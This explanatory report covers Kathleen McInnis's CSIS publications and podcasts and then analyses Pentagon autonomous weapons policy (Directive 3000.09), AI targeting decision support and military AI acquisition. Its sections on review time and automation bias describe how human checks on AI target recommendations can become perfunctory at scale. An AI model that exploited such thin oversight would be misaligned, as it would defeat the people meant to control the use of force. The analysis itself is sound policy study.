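# Kathleen McInnis's CSIS work on military AI, autonomy and human judgment

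## Who is Kathleen McInnis, and what has she published at CSIS on military AI?

Kathleen J. McInnis is a defense policy analyst and novelist. In April 2022 she rejoined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as a senior fellow and director of its Smart Women, Smart Power Initiative. The initiative, which dates from December 2014, publishes research and a podcast on women's influence in security, foreign policy and business. CSIS publishes a good deal on military AI, but searches of its catalog found nothing by McInnis arguing for or against autonomous weapons. Her writing there concerns women, gender and security, and military technology comes up in her interviews with people who build and buy it.

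McInnis was a researcher in the UK House of Commons from 2001 to 2003 and worked at CSIS on US nuclear strategy and European security from 2004 to 2006, according to CSIS (2022), which announced her return. She then joined the Pentagon's policy office, where she helped align American and allied plans for Afghanistan until 2009. According to an older biography, War on the Rocks' *Kathleen McInnis*, she left that job in 2010 and cofounded a consulting company, Caerus Associates, between 2010 and 2012.

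She later advised Congress as a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, on subjects including military operations, civil-military relations and irregular warfare. She holds a doctorate in war studies from King's College London. Her two books are a study of why states pull out of military coalitions (2019) and a novel, *The Heart of War: Misadventures in the Pentagon* (2018). The German Marshall Fund's profile *Kathleen McInnis*, from her CSIS years, lists her research areas as gender and national security, global security strategy, defense policy and transatlantic security, but not AI.

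### Her record at CSIS

The search found no CSIS commentary, report or testimony by McInnis that is mainly about AI. It covered CSIS's listings for the initiative and for military technology, and paired her name with AI, drones, autonomous weapons and future war. One may still exist, perhaps from 2022 or 2023, since the listings mostly run from April 2024 to October 2025. The recent entries on CSIS's *Military Technology* page, where a piece by her on AI weapons would most likely appear, are by other people, such as Katrina Schweiker's February 2026 commentary on technology as a domain of war.

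The search found five written pieces credited to McInnis. Several are about Women, Peace, and Security (WPS), a policy agenda written into US law that covers women's participation in security and how gender shapes conflict.

| Date | Title | Form and authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 12, 2024 | *Advancing Women, Peace, and Security through Security Cooperation in NATO* | Commentary, with Courtney Clarksen and Tyler McAnally | Gender considerations in NATO's work with partner forces |
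| October 15, 2024 | *What Difference Does It Make?* | Report, with Alexis Day | What women contribute to decisions in international affairs |
| November 14, 2024 | *Countering China and Russia* | Brief, with Benjamin Jensen, Audrey Aldisert and Alexis Day | WPS as a tool for the Defense Department |
| November 18, 2024 | *Women: Mission Essential Personnel* | Commentary, McInnis alone | Women in the US armed forces as a military advantage |
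| February 11, 2025 | *Why the Women, Peace, and Security Act Strengthens U.S. Defense Strategy* | Question-and-answer piece, McInnis alone | The WPS law and defense strategy |

The NATO commentary appears on *Gender and International Security*, a CSIS topic page, and the three pieces from autumn 2024 appear in CSIS's *Smart Women, Smart Power*, with short summaries. According to the summaries, the brief proposes that the Defense Department use the WPS tool kit to work better with partner nations and strengthen deterrence. The commentary published four days later calls women in the joint force a decisive American advantage as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea learn from one another. The October report comes closest to addressing human judgment, as it examines what changes when women take part in government decisions.

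Only the last two pieces in the table are by McInnis alone. Four people wrote the brief, so a sentence from it can't safely be quoted as her personal view without some sign of who drafted it.

Outside her work for CSIS, she has also written about judgment. The Atlantic Council's *McInnis writes article on strategy and the arts in Foreign Policy* describes an essay on strategy that she wrote while a fellow there, in which she argued that heavily quantitative approaches are not enough for the hardest problems in international security.

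Technology is much easier to find in McInnis's interviews. She hosted seven episodes of CSIS's podcast *Smart Women, Smart Power* between April and August 2025, according to the descriptions in its feed. In June she spoke with Erin Biggers, a vice president at the defense technology company Vannevar Labs, and in August with Jennifer Ewbank, who had led the CIA's digital innovation team. The other five episodes cover Ukrainian resilience, the Gates Foundation, women in special operations, Russian crimes against Ukrainian children, and an Icelandic civilian's work for NATO.

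For the preceding months, CSIS's *Gender and International Security* lists an episode called "The Weaponization of Data" (January 31, 2025) and a December 2024 event and episode on OpenAI and the new space race. CSIS credits the December episode jointly to McInnis and Lauren Bedula. "Decoding the Pentagon Bureaucracy" came out on November 6, 2024. McInnis also interviewed Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, at a CSIS event on the Pentagon's priorities. Hicks, who shares McInnis's first name and can be mistaken for her, approved the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons.

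### Telling her views from other people's

The CSIS credit "Podcast Episode by Kathleen McInnis" usually means that she asked the questions and someone else supplied the substance, so a credit line alone isn't enough to tell who holds a view. The best evidence of what McInnis thinks is what she wrote under her own name. Her questions as host are weaker evidence, because interviewers often adopt a premise to draw out a guest, though a remark in which she plainly speaks for herself can count as her view. A guest's answers show what the guest thinks, even if McInnis doesn't object to them.

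On October 24, 2025, CSIS released an episode in which McInnis, usually the interviewer, was interviewed by Nina Easton, a media executive, about her time leading the initiative and the research agenda she had shaped. CSIS's *Smart Women, Smart Power Podcast* credits the episode to McInnis in the same form as the others. Because she is answering the questions, it is better evidence of her own opinions than any episode with a technology executive. The description mentions Russia's war in Ukraine and competition with China, but not AI. The episode's own page, CSIS's *A Fresh Perspective on National Security Policy*, already lists her as the initiative's "Former Director".

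Two items from the same initiative could easily be mistaken for work by McInnis on AI. The first is *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief about AI-generated forgeries published on November 1, 2024. CSIS's *Smart Women, Smart Power* lists six authors: Di Cooke, Abigail Edwards, Alexis Day, Devi Nair, Sophia Barkoff and Katie Kelly. McInnis directed the initiative at the time and had co-written a report with Day two weeks earlier, but she did not co-write the brief. The second is the podcast episode of January 9, 2026, "The Global Leadership Reset: AI, Allies, and a Transforming World", in which Emily Harding, vice president of CSIS's Defense and Security Department, interviewed the journalist Mishal Husain. CSIS's *Gender and International Security* credits the episode to Harding and lists nothing by McInnis after October 2025.

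Positions taken by others at CSIS are not necessarily McInnis's either. In 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who work in a different program, the Wadhwani AI Center, published *Defining Autonomy*. The paper argues for a new definition of autonomous weapons and urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and Directive 3000.09

In US policy, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition depends on what the human still has to do, regardless of how the machine is built. The wording has barely changed since the first version of the policy in 2012, which used the term "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. Other governments need not share this definition, and the Congressional Research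 Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on one for lethal autonomous weapon systems.

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions, such as targets, to people who then decide. It can influence who or what gets hit without releasing a weapon itself. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) write in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders are especially interested in such software at the operational level of war, where they must absorb a lot of information quickly before making life-and-death decisions. In the war on Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), used AI tools to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and build strike packages.

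Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. The revision grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for officials and a working group. Breaking Defense reported that it added no major new limits on development.

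Its central rule is about design. Developers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several more concrete duties support that phrase:

- Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.
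- The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions belong to the person and which to the system, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require both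 approvals again.

The exemptions from this senior review are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, provided an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. A similar exemption covers the defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles, and another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

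The directive does not require a person to approve every strike. Its definition suggests this, because a weapon that selects and engages targets without further intervention cannot also require permission for each one. Requiring approval for every strike would therefore amount to a ban, and the directive instead sets out a route to approval. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy, says the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he takes human judgment to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, with somebody accountable for it.

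Horowitz's oldest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly. When more threats come in than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode, in which it engages them faster than any human could. A commander has authorized its use and an operator has chosen the mode, but nobody approves the individual shots. He then imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where communications are jammed. The commander authorizes force, the operator launches the missile, and it finds its own target and cannot be recalled.

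A harder case is an uncrewed aircraft that would be sent to attack enemy bombers and would fire its missiles as it identified them. The last human decision would then cover a whole mission and a class of targets, and might come well before any missile is fired. Horowitz thinks the commander who sent the aircraft remains responsible. His confidence that this is enough human judgment deserves some skepticism, because he is defending his own office's work and wants the Pentagon to field autonomy faster. The directive's text does support his reading of what it requires, since the word "appropriate" lets the level of judgment vary by weapon. He names nuclear weapons as the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on their use.

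Decision-support software that only ranks targets for a human planner appears to fall outside the directive, which does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, or to autonomous cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. Bondar and Mande object that software which assigns targets and directs drones can select and engage in the directive's sense, and that officials still picture the drone when they apply the term. They want the definition to cover any such software that can act without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tighter definitions within the existing framework. It points to weapons that can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them. A policy change could remove the human decision from the use of such a weapon without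 any change to the machine.

The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, required the secretary of defense to issue an updated version within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and news searches found no report that the department had issued the update. All five of McInnis's pieces in the table date from when the 2023 version applied.

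## What does her work say about human judgment, and does it reach machine speed?

McInnis's main CSIS pieces of late 2024 are about who makes security decisions and what those people notice. They don't address human judgment in the narrower sense that matters for weapons, which is a person's assessment of whether, when and how to use force. They also don't address how fast people can check a machine's advice. They mention drones and algorithms in only one short passage, so drawing any lesson for AI means extending her argument.

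### Women in the room

In *What Difference Does It Make?*, McInnis and Day ask what women's presence in international affairs decisions achieves and whether it makes the decisions better. They name two obstacles to an answer: restrictive cultural norms inside foreign affairs and national security organizations, and the lack of objective measures of success. The second seems harder to overcome, because a sound decision can end badly and a crisis can't be rerun with different people making the decisions.

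McInnis and Day based their qualitative analysis on 54 conversations that the initiative's podcast hosted between April 2022 and December 2023 with leading women, and one man, in international affairs. They concluded that women make powerful contributions in some of the world's most influential settings.

That doesn't show that decisions improved. The guests had already reached leading positions, and only one was a man, so there was no real comparison group. Conversations like these can explain how someone spotted a problem that colleagues had overlooked, but not how often that happens or whether a man with the same experience would have missed it. Three defense companies, Thales, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, supported the report.

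### What the gender lens added

CSIS's *Countering China and Russia*, which McInnis wrote with Jensen, Aldisert and Day, has a more elaborate design. Over one year, the team convened six working groups of gender, regional and strategy experts and conducted dozens of interviews. It also visited the US military's Indo-Pacific and European commands, then ran a tabletop exercise to test what it had learned. The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported the work.

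The researchers asked interviewees about the main problems in their daily work without mentioning gender or WPS, and only afterward developed theories about where gender analysis might help. This made interviewees less likely to tailor their answers to what the team wanted, although the team was still looking for uses of WPS when it interpreted the interviews.

The four authors start from deterrence, which they call "a psychological calculation rather than a particular widget or program". To deter a regime, planners need to understand how its leaders think about power and where they are vulnerable. The authors argue that gender is a large part of both, and that planners mostly leave it out. By gender they mean how people and institutions express identity and power, so the term covers men too.

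Their clearest example is China. Decades of the one-child policy left the country with very low birthrates, and the Communist Party is now pressing women to marry and have children, with little success. Women were also at the forefront of the protests against the Covid-19 restrictions, and the party only partly managed to break up feminist networks because its earlier campaigns had focused on male dissenters. An analyst who counts ships and missiles would miss all of this. In Russia, the authors write, Vladimir Putin uses an aggressive ideal of manhood to win support in places such as Chechnya, where his record might otherwise count against him.

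They also found overlooked strengths on the American side. Interviews in Ukraine in August 2023 suggested that investment in civil society since 2014, particularly in women's groups, had helped build the national will to fight. Yet gender rarely comes up in discussions of the Pentagon's two main regional deterrence programs, for Europe and the Pacific. The authors suggest working with women's groups in countries such as Papua New Guinea to monitor Chinese economic coercion, and treating the harassment of women as a possible warning sign, since it almost always accompanies democratic backsliding toward Beijing or Moscow.

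The tabletop exercise gave these ideas only modest support. Players chose military activities for competing with China and Russia, in one version with gender-linked options and in another without them. Most of the results were close:

| What players chose or judged | With gender-linked options | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing partners as the best long-term strategy | 48% | 45% |
| A focus on the Indo-Pacific | 75% | 67% |
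| Risk of escalation | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference |
| Intelligence activities | Chosen less often | Chosen more often |

The authors consider only the intelligence result a meaningful difference. They think players asked for less intelligence because working with civil society groups had given them a better picture of the situation. That may be right, but the exercise recorded what players chose and believed, and players can feel well informed and still be wrong. Two of the authors' statements about long-term competition are also hard to reconcile. They report that players saw greater advantages in the gender-linked activities, but also that there was no major difference between the two versions in how players assessed long-term competitive effects.

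The brief, which has four authors, does not mention AI in its main text. Its conclusion opens with the claim that "war is a centrally human endeavor" and goes on to urge planners to take gender into account. Out of context, the claim would be easy to quote against autonomous weapons.

### People as a military asset

McInnis gives only her own views in *Women: Mission Essential Personnel*, which she published shortly after the 2024 presidential election and addressed largely to the incoming Trump administration. Women made up 17.5 percent of the active-duty force and 19.7 percent of its officers. To retain them, she asks the administration to keep the Pentagon's policies on access to reproductive health care and on preventing sexual harassment and assault.

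Her best example of the advantage they bring is from Afghanistan. For long stretches of the war, American commanders, who were mostly men, learned about local conditions by talking to Afghan men. Those men did not always understand the causes of local grievances, or did not pass them on. The military eventually recognized this gap in its intelligence and formed Female Engagement Teams, groups of servicewomen who built relationships with Afghan women. McInnis says the program is generally viewed as a success, though she offers no measure of what it changed. She also cites Don Steinberg, the ambassador who brokered the Angola accords, who believes the accords collapsed because he failed to include women's perspectives in the negotiation.

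McInnis writes that future battles are unlikely to be decided by who can carry a 60-pound rucksack for 15 miles. She argues that operating a drone, repelling a missile barrage or developing algorithms to defend national infrastructure takes intelligence and operational acumen, and that the country can't do without nearly half of its talent pool.

This argument is about recruitment. The person in her example operates the drone or writes the algorithm, and she doesn't consider drones that pick their own targets. If one operator could launch a hundred of those, the military would need fewer operators, and this part of her argument would be somewhat weaker. The Pentagon is moving in that direction. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to put the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets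 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 1, 2027 as the target date for its initial operating capability.

But her point about talent would still apply, in a different form. Under the plan Vincent describes, the project's leaders would also direct the services on new career fields for robotics, and people still have to design, test and command the machines.

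### How far the argument extends to AI

The Afghan example is the most relevant to AI. Suppose the military had fed years of reports from conversations with local men into a decision-support system and used it to rank the causes of unrest. The data would have lacked the women's accounts, and more computing power would not have supplied them. An officer who had relied on the same reports might have checked the ranking and noticed nothing wrong. This is an inference, since McInnis does not apply her example to software.

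McInnis's work supports the fairly modest claim that the people who choose the data and check the output should know whose accounts are missing, and that a more varied group may be more likely to notice. This matters most for software that interprets a society or recommends people as targets, and much less for a ship's gun tracking an incoming missile, which doesn't depend on understanding local grievances.

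The example does not support the stronger claim that certain decisions must stay with a person. It could even support the opposite claim, because human commanders missed something important for years, and an advocate of automation could argue that software drawing on more sources might have found the gap sooner. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare people, machines and the two together on the same task. Neither of the 2024 studies includes that comparison.

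### Speed and automation bias

Even a well-chosen group of reviewers needs time. A hypothetical headquarters with 20 reviewers, each working 10 hours, has 200 hours of review time. If the software recommends 1,000 targets, that allows 12 minutes for each. If it recommends 10,000, that allows 72 seconds, or 36 seconds per reviewer if two people must review every target.

Suppose 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong. With 12 minutes for each, reviewers might catch 90 percent of the errors and let through 5 of the 50 bad targets. With 72 seconds, they might catch half and let through 250 of 500, so a list ten times as long produces fifty times as many missed errors. These catch rates are made up, but missed errors will grow faster than the list whenever haste makes reviewers less accurate.

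If the list were sorted first, the headquarters could spend 10 minutes on each of the 1,000 hardest cases, which would leave about 13 seconds for each of the other 9,000. Somebody would have to decide which cases are hard. If the software does that too, errors it makes with high confidence will land among the 9,000 that people barely look at.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the problem worse. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators were trained to trust the system's software. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, so automation bias alone doesn't explain the shootdown.

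Experimental evidence suggests that training affects how much people rely on AI, but not linearly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. Still, a short introductory course might make reviewers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

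In the CSIS exercise, players who felt they understood the situation asked for less information. A confident machine summary could have the same effect on a planning staff, but that too is an inference, because the exercise did not involve machine advice.

AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war on Iran shows how much there now is to review. At 12 minutes each, checking the 13,000 or more targets that US forces struck would take at least 2,600 hours, or 130 hours for each of the 20 hypothetical reviewers. At 72 seconds per target, it would take them 13 hours each. The real staffs may have been much larger, and the strikes did not all come at once. Because a count of targets struck also leaves out the recommendations that officers rejected, it can't show how carefully people checked, only that careful checking would have taken a great deal of labor.

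### Where the human decision belongs

One response, which Clayton Swope of CSIS argues for, is to build weapons that can fight without human direction. The case is strongest where an enemy jams communications or attacks faster than people can respond, because a weapon that has to wait for permission may then be useless. But the earlier a commander has to decide where to send the weapon and what to send it against, the more can change before it fires.

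Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, makes the opposing case from his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing on his patrol. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers and nearly costing one his eyesight.

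Ramos thinks that AI that fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer intent from context. He rejects the view, which he attributes to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others, that more data and computing power will solve this problem.

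His story is better evidence for the value of good decision support than for the superiority of human judgment, because every human source agreed and they were wrong. He did provide accountability, since he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. His claim that machines "structurally" cannot do what people do in close combat is a forecast about technology, and one firefight can't establish it. The distinction between cluttered and uncluttered settings is more useful, and Swope's position could still hold in some settings.

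Bondar and Mande propose covering the commanding software, which would move the argument away from the individual weapon. The review-time example supports their approach, because whoever sets the length of the list and the order of the targets has already shaped what a reviewer can do in 72 seconds, even if a person approves every strike. But their broader definition could bring a lot of planning software under rules written for weapons, and officials would need a way to tell a program that suggests from one that in practice decides.

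### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon could address this in its overdue revision of Directive 3000.09. No new text had been reported by early December, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the revision will keep the 2023 phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

President Trump's June order for the revision calls for removing barriers to rapid deployment and for AI that is reliable, steerable and controllable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The revised directive must also ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. This differs from requiring human judgment at the moment of attack. A weapon could stay within its commander's orders and still leave its operator nothing to decide, so the department could meet this condition with or without the 2023 phrase.

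The phrase remained after an earlier rewrite, which an official in 2023 called "a clarification, not a major change", as the U.S. Department of Defense reported at the time. The politics have since become more contentious. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes removing safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also describes a Pentagon policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

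Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, warning that a rapid update could put servicemembers, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

The testing he asked about creates a second speed problem. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) observe that AI models benefit from retraining on fresh battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Even small changes in the data or training can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace. Writing after the September deadline, they still treated the existing directive's senior review as in force, and said time pressure was greatest at that review.

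They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies to review systems during development and catch problems before engineers build further versions on top of them. Companies wouldn't have to take the advice, so the idea would be easy to adopt, but they could also easily ignore it. The proposal could shorten the wait for approval, but an operator with 10,000 recommendations would still have only 72 seconds for each.

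## What do her Pentagon interviews show about how the military adopts AI?

The CSIS conversations usefully explain why the Pentagon is slow to adopt technology, but the explanation comes almost entirely from guests. The most relevant conversation ran on McInnis's podcast, but Beverly Kirk of Syracuse University conducted it. Kirk interviewed Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, on October 15, 2024, at the tenth-anniversary event of Smart Women, Smart Power, and included questions from the audience. McInnis gave the welcome, and the agenda in CSIS's *Smart Women, Smart Power @ 10* lists her as moderator of a later panel on Ukraine.

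In the transcript of CSIS's *Pentagon Priorities Amid Polycrises with Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks* (2024), McInnis speaks only at the start. She describes how the initiative grew from a platform for women's voices into a research program, and she takes no position on AI or Pentagon procurement. Neither autonomous weapons nor Replicator came up, although the deadline for Replicator, the program Hicks had announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, was only ten months away.

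### Hicks on late budgets and bad news

When Kirk asked what most kept the department from moving faster, Hicks named one obstacle outside the Pentagon and one inside. The first is the continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government when Congress has not passed a budget. Agencies generally can't start new programs under one, so a team with a promising tool in October may still be waiting for money in the spring. Hicks was working under the twelfth of her tenure, and she said the department had lost more than five years to continuing resolutions in a little over a decade.

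She blamed Pentagon culture for organizations holding back data because it might make them look bad. She wanted people to "embrace the red" by showing their failing indicators and getting help with them. The department had also issued "data decrees" that required organizations to share data, and she said its inventory of data feeds had grown by about 78 percent over several years.

Hicks talked most about AI when Kirk asked which successes deserved more attention. She chose joint all-domain command and control, an effort to give commanders a shared picture across land, sea, air and other domains. The department started with shared data, then signed contracts with the major cloud companies. It created a Chief Digital and AI Office out of five separate organizations and ran experiments every 90 days. Hicks said this had produced a "minimum viable capability" by the end of 2023, borrowing a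 software term for a first version that people can use and improve. She didn't say what the system could do or how anyone had judged it. When an audience member asked what she would do differently about the AI office, she acknowledged growing pains but didn't name anything she would change.

The setting was friendly. Kirk had worked for Hicks for seven years, and Hicks was reviewing her own record near the end of an administration. Her complaint about late budgets is easy to check, and defense companies share it, but her claims of progress are harder to assess.

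### The interviews McInnis did conduct

Several of McInnis's podcast episodes cover topics close to military AI adoption. In June 2023 she and Kari Bingen, a CSIS colleague, discussed the Pentagon's organizational design, according to CSIS's podcast feed. In February 2024 Melissa Johnson, an acquisition executive at US Special Operations Command, explained how special operations forces buy technology and talked about setting up the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. That November Janine Davidson, chair of the Defense Policy Board, talked with McInnis about her years of navigating the Pentagon, the subject of CSIS's *Decoding the Pentagon Bureaucracy*.

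Other guests came from technology companies. Shannon Clark of Palantir discussed technology for the mental resilience of Navy SEALs in May 2023. In the December 2024 episode on OpenAI, McInnis and Bedula discussed Ashley Pilipiszyn's decision to join the company as an early employee in 2018. CSIS's *Inside Modern Defense Tech* describes a conversation with Erin Biggers about her path from the Air Force to Vannevar Labs and her role in the company's growth. These descriptions give each episode's topic but not its arguments, so they don't show what McInnis or her guests think of military AI.

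There is a transcript of her April 2023 interview with Admiral Linda Fagan, who then led the Coast Guard. In CSIS's *Beyond America’s Coastline*, McInnis asks broad questions about the Arctic, shipping, climate change and recruiting. Fagan brings up technology in her answers, for example when she warns that port cranes bought overseas may contain components from countries with malign intent. McInnis gives her own view that "we can't surge trust overnight", but she is talking about foreign partners. The Coast Guard is also part of the Department of Homeland Security, so the interview provides little evidence about Pentagon purchasing.

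Suzanne Spaulding sat in for McInnis to interview Army Secretary Christine Wormuth in March 2023, according to the transcript of CSIS's *Military Deterrence in an Era of Strategic Competition*, so the interview is easy to misattribute to McInnis.

### From a need to a fielded system

Defense acquisition is how the Pentagon sets requirements for equipment and software, then funds, tests and buys them. An AI system has to get through roughly six stages, which often overlap, before troops can rely on it.

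| Stage | What has to happen | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The military defines the problem and what a solution must do | Hicks, briefly, on linking strategy to capabilities |
| Budget | The department requests money and Congress appropriates it | Hicks, at length |
| Contract | An acquisition office picks a supplier and agrees on terms | Hicks, on cloud services; the Johnson episode, on special operations |
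| Testing | Testers check that the system works in realistic conditions | Hicks mentions 90-day experiments, but not independent testing |
| Security approval | An official accepts the risk of running the software on military networks | Not in the Hicks interview or the episode descriptions |
| Training and use | Units learn the system and change how they work | Hicks, on commanders who use the joint network |

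The security clearances Hicks mentioned are for new employees. Software needs its own approval, and without it a tool can go unused even if it has a contract and satisfied users.

Later stages can take far longer than the contract. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives the example of the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter. Commanders sent an urgent request in 2011, the Navy awarded a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. It then went through six years of development and safety assessments before the Navy could use it in operations in 2019. A faster contract could have saved only a small part of those eight years. A series of accidents grounded the fleet in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

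Jake Steckler is a former Army aviation officer, now at the research organization GovAI, and the Carnegie Endowment published his paper in August 2026. He interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces and the defense industry, and sorted what slows the military down into eight bottlenecks:

- technical problems, such as fitting enough computing power on a small drone
- cultural inertia
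- bureaucratic processes
- political obstacles, including late budgets
- industrial capacity
- testing and evaluation
- integration into units, including training and doctrine
- oversight, meaning the time people take to approve and supervise missions

Hicks's two main obstacles are both on the list, and Steckler's best example supports what she said about culture. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle, so some units left it behind when they deployed. The Army kept the program until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Late budgets don't explain the Army's support for the pairing, but officers had good reasons to report success and few ways to report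 failure.

His evidence on data is less flattering to Hicks. The manager of Project Linchpin, an Army effort to supply trusted AI, said in 2024 that the data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled. Both accounts can be true, because a count of data feeds measures access, and a feed that is good enough for a readiness dashboard may be useless for training a model to recognize vehicles.

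### What happened to Replicator

Replicator is a good test of Hicks's account because she designed it to get around the usual delays. Its goal was to deliver "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. Steckler reports that the program had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. A Switchblade costs about $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

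At those prices, $300 million buys 3,000 Switchblades or 300,000 of the cheap drones. The two weapons aren't equivalent, and American factories couldn't build 300,000 drones for that money anyway. The United States limits Chinese components in its weapons, and one manufacturer says this makes building drones there "literally 100 times more expensive".

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the shortfall. Hicks used money the services already had, because a separate budget line would have meant "new bureaucracy". But since the money came through the services, they could insist on their existing contracting arrangements. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and its officers may have lacked the technical expertise for the job. Two offices then shared the Switchblade purchase, one responsible for the aircraft and the other for the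 munition.

Hicks seems to have lost control at the contract stage because of the shortcut at the budget stage. The problem was who held the money and who could sign contracts, and "culture" is too vague a name for that. Still, it isn't clear that she chose badly, because a separate budget line would have needed approval from Congress, and under a continuing resolution the program might not have started at all. Steckler also blames America's weak industrial base, and the accounts of two unnamed officials aren't enough to establish how much each cause mattered.

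The number of drones delivered is also a poor measure of AI adoption, because most drones still depend heavily on a pilot. Software has spread much faster. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, raised it to 5,000. Maven had been in development since 2017, so these gains took years, but the second increase didn't require a new factory. Steckler warns that the number of targets processed doesn't measure success, just as sortie counts were a bad guide to who was winning in Vietnam.

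A commander can still delay software that is ready to install. During the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a Navy captain put off installing an AI-based update on a warship because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler sees this as a failure of doctrine and training. It may also have been a sensible decision, since a crew under missile attack is in a poor position to learn how a new system fails.

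### Faster buying, and what to keep

The Pentagon has since changed its acquisition system in ways that address some of the complaints about Replicator. It abolished its slow formal process for setting requirements and replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives. Each executive controls a whole category of equipment, which should prevent another split like the one over the Switchblade.

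Steckler sees drawbacks in both reforms. Without agreed minimum standards, companies may not know what to build, and the services may buy systems that can't work together. The new offices must handle contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity at once, after the department lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. Central control doesn't guarantee speed either. A single office has run the F-35 fighter program since 2001, and the program has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

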